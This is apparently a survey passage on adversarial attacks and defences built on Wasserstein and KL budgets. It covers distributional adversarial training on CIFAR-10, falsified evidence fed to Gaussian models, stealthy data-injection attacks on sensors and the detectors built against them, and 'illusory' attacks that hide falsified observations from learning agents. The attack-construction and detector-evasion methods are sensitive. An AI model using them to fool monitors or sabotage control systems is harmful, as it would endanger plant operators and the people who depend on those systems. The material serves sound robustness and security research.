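| Per-image limit, AutoAttack | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Shared order-2 budget, cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Shared order-2 budget, DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
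| Shared order-2 budget, ReDLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

Three of the four results for cross-entropy and DLR are higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack. These three cannot be the true worst case, because the attacker with the shared budget could have used AutoAttack's images, so the search must have failed. With ReDLR, accuracy drops, as expected, by 12 to 14 percentage points, but 45.5% and 61.7% are still only upper bounds on accuracy under the worst shift.

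Bai and colleagues also estimate a lower bound on accuracy under attack without running an attack. Let $C$ be the average loss on correctly classified images and $W$ the average loss on misclassified ones. Turning a correct answer into a wrong one raises the loss by about $W-C$, so an attack that raises the average loss by $\delta\Upsilon$ can lower accuracy by at most about $\delta\Upsilon/(W-C)$. If $C=0.2$, $W=2.2$ and $\delta\Upsilon=0.1$, accuracy falls by at most about five percentage points. For 100 images, computing this estimate and a corresponding upper bound took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 3 to 39 minutes for AutoAttack.

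The estimate is valid only in the limit of small radii, so it is not a certificate. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the "lower bound" on some networks' accuracy was higher than their accuracy under an actual attack.

### Training against a shared budget

The same four researchers later trained networks against their attack. In the 2025 paper on Wasserstein distributional adversarial training, they extend TRADES, a method that penalizes a network for answering differently on an image and its attacked version. A shared budget is awkward for this purpose because networks train on small batches, while $\Upsilon$ and the projection depend on the whole dataset. Their solution gives each batch $B$ a budget of

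$$\delta_B=\delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

with $\Upsilon$ estimated from a random tenth of the training set. Two equal batches with values of 3 and 1 and an overall radius of 0.1 would receive 0.134 and 0.045, the same split as in the two-point example.

They trained five robust networks from RobustBench for up to 20 more epochs each on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and order 2. The table gives accuracy before and after this training.

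| Original training | Clean images | Per-image attack | Shared-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 100 epochs | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only, 115 epochs | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| With external images, 400 epochs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| With 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
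| With 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Accuracy under the shared-budget attack rose for all five networks. Robustness to per-image attacks fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three networks that had originally trained on extra data, although the abstract says the training maintained it. The paper attributes the drop to the additional training using only the original CIFAR-10 images.

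The table shows the best of eight settings for each network. For the network with external images, the other seven settings all lowered accuracy under the shared-budget attack, so the best setting's gain of about one point may be luck. Testing also used the same 20-step attack as training. The experiments on Wasserstein budgets for single images showed how much a network can overfit to one attack. Nobody has yet tried a stronger shared-budget attack on these networks.

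Wang trains against an attacker that turns each example into a cloud of points instead of moving it to one place. The method limits the Sinkhorn discrepancy, which adds an entropy term of weight $\epsilon$ to the transport cost. With the constraint replaced by a price $\lambda$ and half the squared distance as the cost, the worst-case density around example $x_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(z)}{\lambda\epsilon}-\frac{\|z-x_i\|^2}{2\epsilon}\Big).$$

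If the loss is linear, this distribution is a Gaussian centred on the point the plain penalty attack would choose, with variance $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. The algorithm samples from it by taking gradient steps with added noise. Because of the noise, Wang can prove convergence without requiring a large $\lambda$.

The experiments compare this method with the plain penalty version on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wang tuned both methods to keep the Euclidean size of the training perturbations to at most 4% of the average image's length, then attacked the networks with standard L2-limited gradient steps. On MNIST, the Sinkhorn networks made fewer errors than the plain ones at every attack size, with $\epsilon=0.1$ working best against weak attacks and $\epsilon=1$ against strong ones. On CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=0.01$ already improved on the plain method. These tests measure resistance to attacks on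 individual images, so they do not show how the networks would perform on a shifted dataset.

### Reweighting under a KL budget

With the attacked distribution first, a finite KL budget $\kappa$ confines the attacker to inputs that are already in the data, so the attacker can only change their weights. The best weights are

$$q_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\lambda},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen to use up the budget. For two examples with losses 0 and 1, equal weights give an average loss of 0.5. Moving the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 raises it to 0.6 and costs

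$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}\approx0.020.$$

If the attacker multiplies the weight of each example $i$ by $1+a_i$ and the budget is small, the KL divergence is about half the average of $a_i^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a KL budget of $\kappa$ then limits the gain in average loss to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses. In the example, $\sigma=0.5$ and the formula gives 0.100. The limit grows with the square root of the budget, so doubling the limit takes four times the budget.

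A KL ball models a change in the mix of cases. If a tenth of the photographs in a dataset show night scenes, a budget of 0.02 lets the attacker raise their share to about 16.5%, but the attacker cannot darken a daytime photograph. Performance within the ball does not measure robustness to adversarial examples, because a network with zero loss on every training image has zero loss under any reweighting, even if changing each pixel by one grey level would fool it.

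Wasserstein balls have the opposite limitation. Changing a day scene into a night scene counts as the full distance between them, however common night scenes may become in practice.

### Combining movement and reweighting

An attacker may face both kinds of opportunity. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, define a divergence that pays for them in two stages:

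$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_\eta\big\{D(\eta\,\|\,P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\}.$$

The attacker first reweights $P$ into an intermediate distribution $\eta$, at a cost of $D$, and then moves the examples of $\eta$ to form $Q$, at a transport cost of $C$. When $D$ is the KL divergence and the total budget is $\delta$, the worst-case loss is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\lambda\log\frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i^\lambda/\lambda}\Big\},\qquad \ell_i^\lambda=\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda c(x_i,z)\big].$$

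This is the reweighting problem with each loss replaced by the loss after the penalty attack, minus the penalty for the movement. Examples whose loss remains high after this subtraction get more weight. Training has to optimize only one or two extra numbers, so the method takes little more computation than ordinary adversarial training.

Birrell and Ebrahimi added reweighting to the existing methods TRADES, MART and UDR. MART concentrates on images that the network classifies with little confidence, and UDR replaces the hard limit on movement with a soft penalty. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

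| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, reweighted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | 48.4% | 48.6% | 41.9% | 43.8% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 49.9% |
| MART | 48.2% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

The abstract's improvements of 1.9 and 2.1 points are smaller than some in the table because they compare the reweighted methods with versions of TRADES that use UDR's soft penalty, while the table compares methods with the same transport cost. For TRADES and MART, that cost is zero within the usual radius and movement beyond it is forbidden, so the whole budget goes to reweighting. Accuracy on clean images was unchanged for TRADES on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.9 to 3 points in the other five cases. Most of the figures without reweighting come from an earlier paper, and the results don't include the spread across training runs. The 0.2-point gain for UDR on CIFAR-10 is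 too small to count as evidence.

A shared budget needs an exchange rate between KL divergence and movement, which have different units. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, avoid this with separate budgets, $\varepsilon$ for movement and $\tau$ for reweighting. For KL divergence, their small-budget formula is

$$V(\varepsilon,\tau)\approx V(0,0)+\varepsilon\,\Upsilon+\sigma\sqrt{2\tau},$$

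which adds the two earlier gains. Suppose the example with loss 0 has gradient 3, the one with loss 1 has gradient 1, and the budgets are 0.1 and 0.020. The formula gives $0.5+0.224+0.100=0.824$. The exact value for linear losses is 0.805, because reweighting favours the example with the smaller gradient and makes movement less profitable. Such interactions disappear from the leading terms as the budgets shrink.

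Their application is deep hedging, in which a neural network learns trades that offset the risk of having sold an option. Each example is a whole path of market prices. In their main experiment, they simulated a market with random volatility and changed its long-run behaviour steadily over eight blocks of paths. They trained on the first five blocks, chose the budgets on the sixth and tested on the last two. They measured risk as the average loss in the worst cases.

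On the final block, this risk was 8.99 after training without an attack. It fell to 8.13 with reweighting alone, to 7.81 with movement alone and to 7.27 with both, which is 19% lower than without an attack. The standard deviations across five runs were 0.2 to 0.4, so the combination clearly improves on no attack, but the difference between the two single attacks is within the noise. Giving recent paths more weight from the start lowered all four figures slightly.

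The reweighting attack gave more weight to training paths on which the network already lost heavily. The movement attack mostly made paths more jagged without changing the final price much, which disrupts the sequence of trades more than the option's payoff.

### A stress test for black-box models

All these attacks need the loss or its gradient, but the method in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) needs only the model's outputs. It fixes a property of the shifted data, such as the average age, and finds the distribution with that property that is closest to the original in $W_2$. The method chooses this shift without using the model, so the result shows how the model responds to one particular change, which may be much less harmful than the worst change of the same size.

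If a feature's average has to rise by $s$, the closest distribution moves every example by exactly $s$, because any other way of raising the average gives a mean squared movement above $s^2$. To raise the average age, the method therefore adds the same number of years to everyone's age and leaves all other features unchanged. To raise the average brightness of images, it adds the same amount to every pixel.

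Monteiro and Loubes tested four kinds of model on the Adult Income dataset, which has 48,842 people and a label for income above $50,000. They shifted the average of one feature at a time in 21 steps, from its 5th to its 95th percentile. Raising the average years of education increased the share of people whom the models predicted to earn above $50,000. Raising the average age increased that share only up to an age of about 50. Large shifts in either feature changed the predicted label for nearly 10% of people.

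On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing, they trained a network with 91% accuracy. The strongest brightening changed almost 20% of its answers, while darkening had little effect. They report no accuracy on the shifted data because they have no true labels for it. The true income of someone whose education has changed is unknown, but a brighter picture of a bag still shows a bag, so they could have measured accuracy in the image experiment.

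They also compared their shift with a method that reaches the same average by reweighting the data, as with a KL ball. As the average age rose, reweighting steadily increased the share of high-income predictions, whereas under the shift the share peaked in middle age, which Monteiro and Loubes consider more realistic. The two methods model different changes, since reweighting gives more weight to older people in the data, along with their actual jobs and marriages, while the shift adds years to everyone, including people who are already old, and keeps their other features fixed. At the end of the range, the average age equals the 95th percentile of the original data, so the resulting population is hard to call plausible.

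Someone who supplies the data for an audit could also use a shift to hide a model's bias. A common measure of fairness divides the share of women who receive a favourable prediction by the share of men. When Monteiro and Loubes raised everyone's capital gains by the same amount, this ratio rose, although the model had not changed. A general increase in favourable predictions is enough to raise the ratio. For example, if 10% of women and 25% of men receive favourable predictions, the ratio is 0.4. If the shift then turns half of the unfavourable predictions in each group into favourable ones, the shares become 55% and 62.5%, and the ratio rises to 0.88.

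### Choosing the radius

Choosing a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability does not work for images. The bound that Bai and colleagues use for the expected distance between $N$ samples and their source shrinks only as $N^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and $n=3{,}072$, that factor is 0.996, so the data hardly reduce the bound.

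For markets that change over time, Schneider and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the next period. Its radius has one term for sampling error, which falls as more past paths are included, and another for drift, which rises as older paths are included. In the experiments, they chose both budgets by validation performance instead of using the formula, which contains constants that depend on the dimension.

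A radius copied from per-image attacks has a different meaning when all the images share one budget. An order-2 radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move 4% of the images by 40 grey levels each if the rest are left unchanged, and people may well notice a change of that size. Bai and colleagues used smaller radii, of at most 1/255, when they tested their accuracy bounds for shared L-infinity budgets.

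If the radius is too large, the attacker can destroy the information that the model is supposed to learn. Wang reports that with $\epsilon=1$, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. Here $\epsilon$ is the weight of the entropy term, not the radius, but it also controls how far the attacked examples spread. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 1 per coordinate is enough noise to hide the image.

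A large reweighting budget causes a different problem. Putting all the weight on the tenth of the examples with the highest losses gives a KL divergence of $\ln10\approx2.3$. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the mislabeled examples are likely to be that tenth, and a model trained with this budget would learn mainly from them.

Even a budget that works well on validation data may be wrong for later data. In a second experiment, Schneider and colleagues fitted market models to the prices of five stocks in three successive periods and used them to simulate training, validation and test paths. They generated the training paths in two ways for each stock, which gave ten comparisons. Training against the combined attack led to lower risk than training against either single attack in all ten, but it beat training with no attack in only six and matched it in three. The historical prices had fallen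 more sharply in the training and validation periods than in the test period, so some of the protection was against a shift that did not occur in the test period.

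## Attacks on Gaussian and sequential models under KL divergence

In most of the attacks so far, a divergence has limited how much the attacker could change, but a divergence can also measure the damage. Someone who falsifies a sensor's readings wants to shift the victim's conclusions as far as possible while the readings still look normal. KL divergence can measure both effects, so the attacker tries to raise it for the conclusions while keeping it low for the readings.

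### Divergence between a classifier's answers

For a classifier, the damage can be the divergence between its answers before and after the change. Let $p_x$ be the class probabilities that the network gives for an input $x$. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,p_{x+\delta}).$$

The budget is still an ordinary norm on the input, and KL divergence appears only in the objective. Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced this attack in 2015 as part of virtual adversarial training, which adds the resulting KL divergence to the training loss. Since the network's own output replaces the label, the method also works on unlabelled data. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a constant times the largest KL divergence the attack finds.

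If an attack lowers the probability of one of two classes from 0.9 to 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.226. Lowering it to 0.1 gives 1.76. These values do not depend on which class is correct, so an attack that corrects a mistake also counts as damage. A network that gives the same answer to every input would always have zero divergence, so TRADES also needs the ordinary classification loss.

The KL divergence is zero at $\delta=0$ and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient attack cannot start from the clean input. TRADES therefore starts from a small random displacement. Virtual adversarial training uses the approximation $\tfrac12\delta^\top I(x)\delta$, where $I(x)$ is the Fisher information with respect to the input rather than the parameters, and looks for the direction in which this approximation grows fastest. For a two-class logistic model with weights $w$, the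 approximation is $\tfrac12p(1-p)(w^\top\delta)^2$, so the same small perturbation gives a value about 25 times as large at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.99$. The approximation can badly understate the divergence for large changes. For example, when a probability moves from 0.99 to 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.64, but the approximation gives 0.10.

Two of the 2025 studies in the previous section extended TRADES, one with a budget shared across the dataset and the other with reweighting.

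### Altering the evidence given to a Gaussian model

A Gaussian model can infer unknown quantities $Y$ from observed evidence $Z$. In the setting of Caballero and colleagues, an attacker intercepts the true evidence $z'$ and passes on $z$ instead. The victim's conclusion about $Y$ is a Gaussian with mean and covariance

$$m(z)=\mu_Y+B(z-\mu_Z),\qquad S=\Sigma_{YY}-B\Sigma_{ZY},\qquad B=\Sigma_{YZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}.$$

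Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the model's means and covariances. The matrix $S$ does not depend on $z$, so false evidence moves the conclusion without changing the victim's confidence in it. The formula for Gaussians with equal covariance then gives the damage:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12(z-z')^\top Q\,(z-z'),\qquad Q=B^\top S^{-1}B.$$

Suppose $Y$ and $Z$ are single variables with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. Then $B=0.8$ and $S=1-0.64=0.36$. Moving the evidence by 1 shifts the conclusion by 0.8, or 1.33 standard deviations, and the KL divergence is $\tfrac12\times0.64/0.36=0.889$. At a correlation of 0.99, the same move shifts the conclusion only slightly more, by 0.99, but the KL divergence is 24.6 because the victim's distribution is much more concentrated around the wrong answer.

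The attacker also wants the false evidence to look ordinary. Caballero and colleagues measure this by its log-density relative to the most likely evidence, $-\tfrac12(z-\mu_Z)^\top\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}(z-\mu_Z)$. This scores a single observation and is not a divergence between two distributions. It measures the distance from the model's mean, not from the true evidence. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on damage and plausibility, the attacker solves

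$$\max_{z\in\mathcal Z}\ w_1(z-z')^\top Q(z-z')-w_2(z-\mu_Z)^\top\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}(z-\mu_Z),$$

where $\mathcal Z$ is the set of values the attacker is willing to report. Since the objective is quadratic, this is a quadratic program when linear constraints define $\mathcal Z$.

### Finite optima and attacks at the edge

In the two-variable example with zero means, $Q=1.778$, so the coefficient of $z^2$ is $1.778w_1-w_2$. If $w_2$ exceeds $1.778w_1$, the penalty eventually outgrows the damage and the objective has a finite peak. With $w_1=1$, $w_2=4$ and true evidence of 1, the attacker's best false value is $-0.8$, which causes a KL divergence of 2.88. This value is closer to the mean than the true value, so it looks more plausible. At the same weights, if the true evidence equals the mean, the attacker does best to leave it unchanged.

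With $w_2=1$, the damage grows faster than the penalty, so the attacker chooses an endpoint of the allowed interval. The attacker may also choose an endpoint when the peak is finite. If the evidence can change by at most 0.5, the best false value is 0.5 at either weight.

With several variables, the objective has a finite peak whenever

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}>\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest correlation between any weighted sum of the evidence and any weighted sum of the unknowns. An attacker can then find the optimum efficiently if $\mathcal Z$ is convex. Below this threshold, the damage outgrows the penalty in at least one direction, so the optimum lies on the boundary of $\mathcal Z$, and finding it is computationally hard in general. Caballero and colleagues use simpler sufficient conditions based on the separate eigenvalues of the two matrices. Their conditions leave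 some weights undecided that a direct calculation would settle.

The optimum need not be at a corner of $\mathcal Z$. When there are more evidence variables than unknowns, some combinations of changes do not affect the conclusion. The attacker can use these combinations only to improve plausibility, so the attacker may leave some variables strictly inside their limits.

### House prices, loans and a moving object

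Caballero and colleagues first attacked a model of house prices in the 15 counties of Arizona. They fitted the model to monthly price indices from 2016 to 2023, then used it to infer the missing January 2000 values for four counties from those of the other eleven. The attacker could alter each known value by at most $15,000. They scaled the two goals to comparable sizes and weighted them equally, and the resulting attack caused a KL divergence of 255. It changed eight of the eleven known values by the full $15,000 and the other three by less. One county's estimate fell from $109,000 to $77,000, and another's rose from $45,000 to $75,000.

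In the second example, a linear regression predicts the interest rate on a loan from seven facts about the loan and the borrower. The attacker could change each fact by at most 10%. The attack lowered the predicted rate from 12.7% to 12.1%, with a KL divergence of only 0.007.

The housing attack thus caused about 36,000 times as much damage by this measure. Most of the difference comes from how certain the two models were. A KL divergence of 255 means the victim's conclusion shifted by 22.6 standard deviations, while 0.007 means it shifted by 0.12. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that treating the monthly prices as independent was ill-advised. That assumption may have made the housing model far too confident. A lender concerned with financial losses would need a different measure, since a small shift in the rate can be costly across many loans.

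In the second attack, the attacker had uncertain beliefs about the model and averaged the objective over 10,000 models drawn from those beliefs. For comparison, a third attack changed the evidence at random within the same limits.

| Attacker's knowledge | KL, house prices | KL, loan |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 255 | 0.007 |
| Uncertain beliefs | 257 | 0.0006 |
| Random changes | 109 | 0.005 |

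The attacker's uncertainty made no practical difference to the attack on house prices but cut the damage to the loan prediction by more than 90%. In the loan example, the attacker's beliefs were centred on the true regression coefficients but were very vague, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points per unit of each variable. The exact attack moved three of the variables by 7 to 9 units and changed the rate by only 0.6 points, so the uncertain attacker had little idea whether a given change would raise or lower the rate.

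The attacker's wrong beliefs mattered in the housing example too. Across four alternative sets of beliefs, the KL divergence ranged from 38 to 310. An attacker who believed average prices were twice their true level did less damage than random changes did. Caballero and colleagues suggest that hiding a model's parameters may itself be a defence. The loan example supports this, but the housing model was so sensitive that even random changes did 43% as much damage as the exact attack.

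An attacker whose beliefs about the model's parameters are right on average can still choose a different attack from a fully informed attacker, because damage is not linear in those parameters. In the two-variable example, suppose the attacker thinks the correlation is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. The average of these values is the true correlation, 0.8, but the expected KL divergence from moving the evidence by 1 is 1.31 instead of 0.889. At some weights, the uncertain attacker therefore goes to the edge when a fully informed one would stop at a finite peak.

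The third example tracks an object moving at nearly constant velocity, using eleven noisy position readings in each of two directions. When the attacker gave damage a weight of only 0.1, the false readings stayed close to the true ones. At higher weights, the attack either turned the apparent path or slowed the apparent motion, depending on the weight and the size of the allowed changes. Both effects were by-products of maximizing the divergence in the joint conclusion about position and velocity, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong conclusion, such as a false destination, would need a different objective.

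### Limits on sensor residuals

False readings in a control system change the physical state, because the controller acts on them. In *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems* (Ye and Tang, 2025), the attacker adds Gaussian noise to the measurements of a chemical process. The attacker wants the KL divergence between the long-run distributions with and without the attack to be large for the process states and their estimates, but small for the measurements.

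Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, measure damage by the operator's costs, which combine squared deviations from a target path with control effort. They measure detectability by the log-likelihood ratio of the operator's prediction errors under attack versus normal operation. The average of this log-likelihood ratio during an attack is a KL divergence with the attacked distribution as its first argument.

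A risk assessor can use the same trade-off to bound the worst damage. Milošević and colleagues calculate the highest probability that an attack within their limit on the average KL divergence of the residuals per step will push any one critical quantity, such as a temperature, out of its safe range at any one step.

For the attacks they study, the residuals are Gaussian, and the attacker's choices change only their mean, in a linear way. The type of attack determines their covariance $\Sigma_R$. Suppose there are $n$ sensors and $N+1$ steps, the limit per step is $\epsilon$, and normal residuals are independent with unit variance. The KL limit then becomes a bound on the mean shift $r$ of the whole residual sequence:

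$$\|r\|^2\ \le\ 2(N+1)\epsilon-\big[\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_R-(N+1)n-\ln\det\Sigma_R\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the part of the budget taken up by a change in the spread of the residuals. If it exceeds the whole budget, no attack is allowed. Otherwise, the allowed attacks form a convex set, and finding the largest possible shift in the mean of each critical quantity at each step is a convex problem. Because the variance is fixed and the safe range is symmetric, the largest shift also gives the highest probability of leaving the range. Solving these problems and taking the highest resulting probability therefore gives the exact worst case for one quantity at one step. The probability that any critical quantity leaves its safe range at some point during the attack may be higher.

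One test of the method used a simulated process with three tanks of water. The operator has to keep one tank at a constant temperature by adding hot water from another and cold water from the third. Two communication links were unprotected, and the question was which to secure first. Attacks that blocked signals did more damage through one link, while false, biased or replayed signals did more through the other, so an assessor who considered only one type of attack could have protected the wrong link. Attacks that swapped signals between devices were always too visible to satisfy the limit, although an earlier study without noise had rated them about as damaging as blocked or biased signals.

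Longer attacks did not always do more damage. For most types of attack, the damage levelled off quickly as the number of steps rose from 2 to 50. A constant bias became less damaging. Milošević and colleagues attribute this to the limit being harder to satisfy over a longer period when the attacker has no additional choices.

The limit in the main comparison was also fairly loose. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and 11 steps, an attack that only shifts the mean can reach a total KL divergence of 3.3. A detector built with knowledge of the attack could then tell attacked sequences from normal ones with 90% accuracy, though a general-purpose detector may miss them.

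The bound on damage fails if an attack can move a critical quantity without affecting the residuals. The attacker can then push the probability of leaving the safe range toward one, however tight the alarm threshold is. The defender would need another measurement that the attack does affect, from a sensor the attacker cannot reach.

### A detector designed for the least visible attack

A defender can also use KL divergence to design a detector. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, consider an attacker who adds a constant bias to some of the sensors. For a given detector, they find the least visible bias that still causes a set amount of damage. They then choose the detector that makes this worst-case bias as visible as possible:

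$$\max_L\ \min_{a}\ \mathrm{KL}(\text{residual with bias }a\,\|\,\text{normal residual})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{damage}(a)\ge1.$$

The design variable $L$ is the gain, which determines how strongly the detector corrects its state estimate after each measurement. The residuals with and without the bias are Gaussians with equal covariance, so the KL divergence is again half the square of the mean shift, measured in standard deviations.

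The best gain depends on when the defender wants to detect the attack. Dong and Teixeira prove that the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state of a noisy linear system, is optimal at the moment the attack begins. It makes the normal residuals as small as possible, so a sudden bias stands out. But over the following steps, the filter gradually accepts the false readings, and its predictions move toward them. Suppose a system with one variable keeps 80% of its value at each step, and the detector has a gain of 0.4. In the long run, only a third of the bias remains in the residual, because

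$$\frac{1-0.8}{1-0.8+0.4}=\frac13.$$

The KL divergence therefore falls to a ninth of its initial value. A smaller gain leaves more of the bias in the residual but makes normal predictions less accurate. If the system keeps all of its value at each step, the residual eventually returns to normal even though the bias remains.

Dong and Teixeira simulated the temperatures of six connected rooms with five sensors, three of which the attacker controlled. They set the alarm threshold to give false alarms at 0.5% of steps. The bias hardest for the Kalman filter to detect crossed the threshold when it began but soon dropped below it. A randomly chosen bias that caused the same damage stayed above the threshold. Two new designs, one for the step after the attack begins and one for the long run, kept detecting even the biases that were hardest for them.

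They also tested the detectors against a slowly growing bias, with four sensors under attack. The probability of an alarm eventually approached one for both new designs, but stayed well below one for the Kalman filter and for a neural network that predicted the readings. The long-run design was the fastest of all the detectors.

These designs work better when the designer knows which sensors an attacker can reach. When Dong and Teixeira designed the long-run detector as if all five sensors were vulnerable, attacks on three sensors became harder to detect. The designs also test each residual separately, which keeps the calculations manageable but ignores the evidence that accumulates over many readings. In the slow-attack test, a competing detector that used a window of past residuals reached a high detection probability, though with a longer delay.

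### Limits on an agent's observations

A learning agent chooses actions from what it observes, so an attacker can lower its reward by falsifying its observations. *Illusory Attacks* limits KL(unattacked ‖ attacked), the KL divergence between the distributions of trajectories without and with an attack. It illustrates such attacks with a one-step task that starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses between two actions. Its reward depends on both the state and the action, and averages 1 without an attack.

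An unrestricted attacker always shows the agent the wrong state, which lowers the average reward to 0. But the state that should appear in a third of episodes now appears in two thirds of them. The KL divergence is $\tfrac13\ln2=0.231$ per episode, so an agent that counts how often each state appears would notice the change after a few dozen episodes.

To stay undetectable, the attacker shows the wrong state every time the rarer state occurs and half the time when the more common one occurs. The rarer state then appears in $\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13$ of episodes, the same as without the attack. The KL divergence is zero, so no test on the observations can detect the attack, and the average reward is only $\tfrac16$.

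An attacker with an intermediate budget can achieve much of the remaining gain. If the attacker falsifies three quarters of the more common cases, the average reward falls to $\tfrac1{12}$, halfway between the two attacks, with a KL divergence of only 0.057, a quarter of that of the unrestricted attack.

A norm budget would treat these attacks differently, because each false observation replaces one state with the other, which may be a large change in pixels or sensor units. The undetectable attack makes this replacement in two thirds of episodes. It stays undetectable because the starting state is random, so the agent cannot predict which state it should see. If the task always began in the same state, showing the other one even once would reveal the attack.

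The agent in this example also receives no separate evidence about its true situation. The paper assumes it cannot use an independent reward signal to check for attacks, partly because many tasks give rewards late or rarely. An agent that saw its true reward after every episode could notice that good decisions no longer earned high rewards, even if its observations looked normal.

For larger control tasks, *Illusory Attacks* trains the attacker with reinforcement learning. The algorithm alternates between improving the attack and adjusting a penalty on the estimated KL divergence, which rises when the divergence is over the limit and falls when it is under. (The printed formula subtracts this penalty from a reward that the attacker wants to minimize, which would encourage a large divergence. The penalty should be added.)

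The paper reports that these attacks were significantly harder for automated detectors to find in benchmark simulations than earlier attacks on observations. When agents were equipped with such detectors, the detectors caught the earlier attacks and made them ineffective, but the new attacks still lowered the agents' rewards. A small study also suggested that the new attacks were harder for people to spot, which the paper attributes to false observations that still seem to follow the physics of the task. The paper calls for better anomaly detectors and for protecting the hardware and the wider system.

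### Errors in the model of normal behaviour

In all these simulations, the researchers specified the system themselves or could sample from it as often as they liked. The owner of a real plant has only an approximate model and a limited record of normal operation. Dong and Teixeira measured how much this could affect detection by changing the simulated system without updating the detectors. The table gives the false-alarm rate and the average delay before detection, in steps.

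| Detector and measure | No model error | 10% error | 15% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter, false alarms | 0.50% | 0.54% | 0.60% | 4.02% |
| Design for one step after onset, false alarms | 0.50% | 0.58% | 0.85% | 6.00% |
| Design for the long run, false alarms | 0.50% | 0.67% | 1.32% | 8.00% |
| Kalman filter, delay | 43.7 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 39.0 |
| Design for one step after onset, delay | 29.2 | 28.8 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
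| Design for the long run, delay | 25.0 | 24.3 | 23.8 | 20.9 |

The new designs were faster than the Kalman filter at every level of error, but their false-alarm rates also rose more. The long-run design was the most sensitive to both attacks and mistakes in the model. Dong and Teixeira attribute its shorter delay at 20% error mainly to larger fluctuations in the residuals, so the shorter delay is not an improvement.

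An error in the assumed noise has a similar effect. If the true standard deviation of all five residuals is 10% higher than the model assumes, a threshold set for a 0.5% false alarm rate gives 1.7%. For one residual, the KL divergence between the true and assumed distributions is about 0.01 per reading. Over 1,000 independent readings, this adds up to nearly 10, more than the total budget of 3.3 in the tank example. A detector that accumulates evidence over time would therefore eventually raise an alarm even without an attack.

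An attack that satisfies a KL limit in a simulator may be easy to detect on a real robot whose cameras and motors behave differently. Simulations also cannot show how often attackers gain access to particular sensors, or whether operators respond to an alarm in time. Even checking the false-alarm rate requires a long record of normal operation. At a rate of 0.5%, collecting about 100 false alarms takes 20,000 steps without an attack.

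## Human judgements and learned measures of image similarity

A detector in a control system can calculate likelihoods and compare them with a threshold, but the inspector of a photograph is often a person. The budget in most image attacks is meant to keep that person from noticing the change. Whether a small norm or divergence does so depends on human vision, so researchers have had to test this by showing people altered images.

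### What people notice at a given pixel distance

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images within an Lp budget look alike. They recruited 399 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and asked each to label 25 small images with one of ten categories. One group saw clean images and a second saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third saw images about as close to the originals, but designed to mislead people as well as the network. If people label an altered image differently from its original, the two cannot look alike. The table gives the share of correct labels.

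| Distance from the original | Clean images | Attack on the network only | Attack on people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% of pixels changed, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity distance of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team turned one digit into another by redrawing a few pixels by hand in a photo editor, so a small norm is not sufficient for similarity. It isn't necessary either. Sharif and colleagues point to slightly rotated CIFAR-10 images that look like the originals but lie at an L2 distance of 15.8 or more from them.

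The two CIFAR-10 budgets were large. The L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the radius of 0.5 used in the robustness experiments described earlier, and the L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Labelling is also a coarse test, because someone can notice speckle all over a picture of a frog and still call it a frog.

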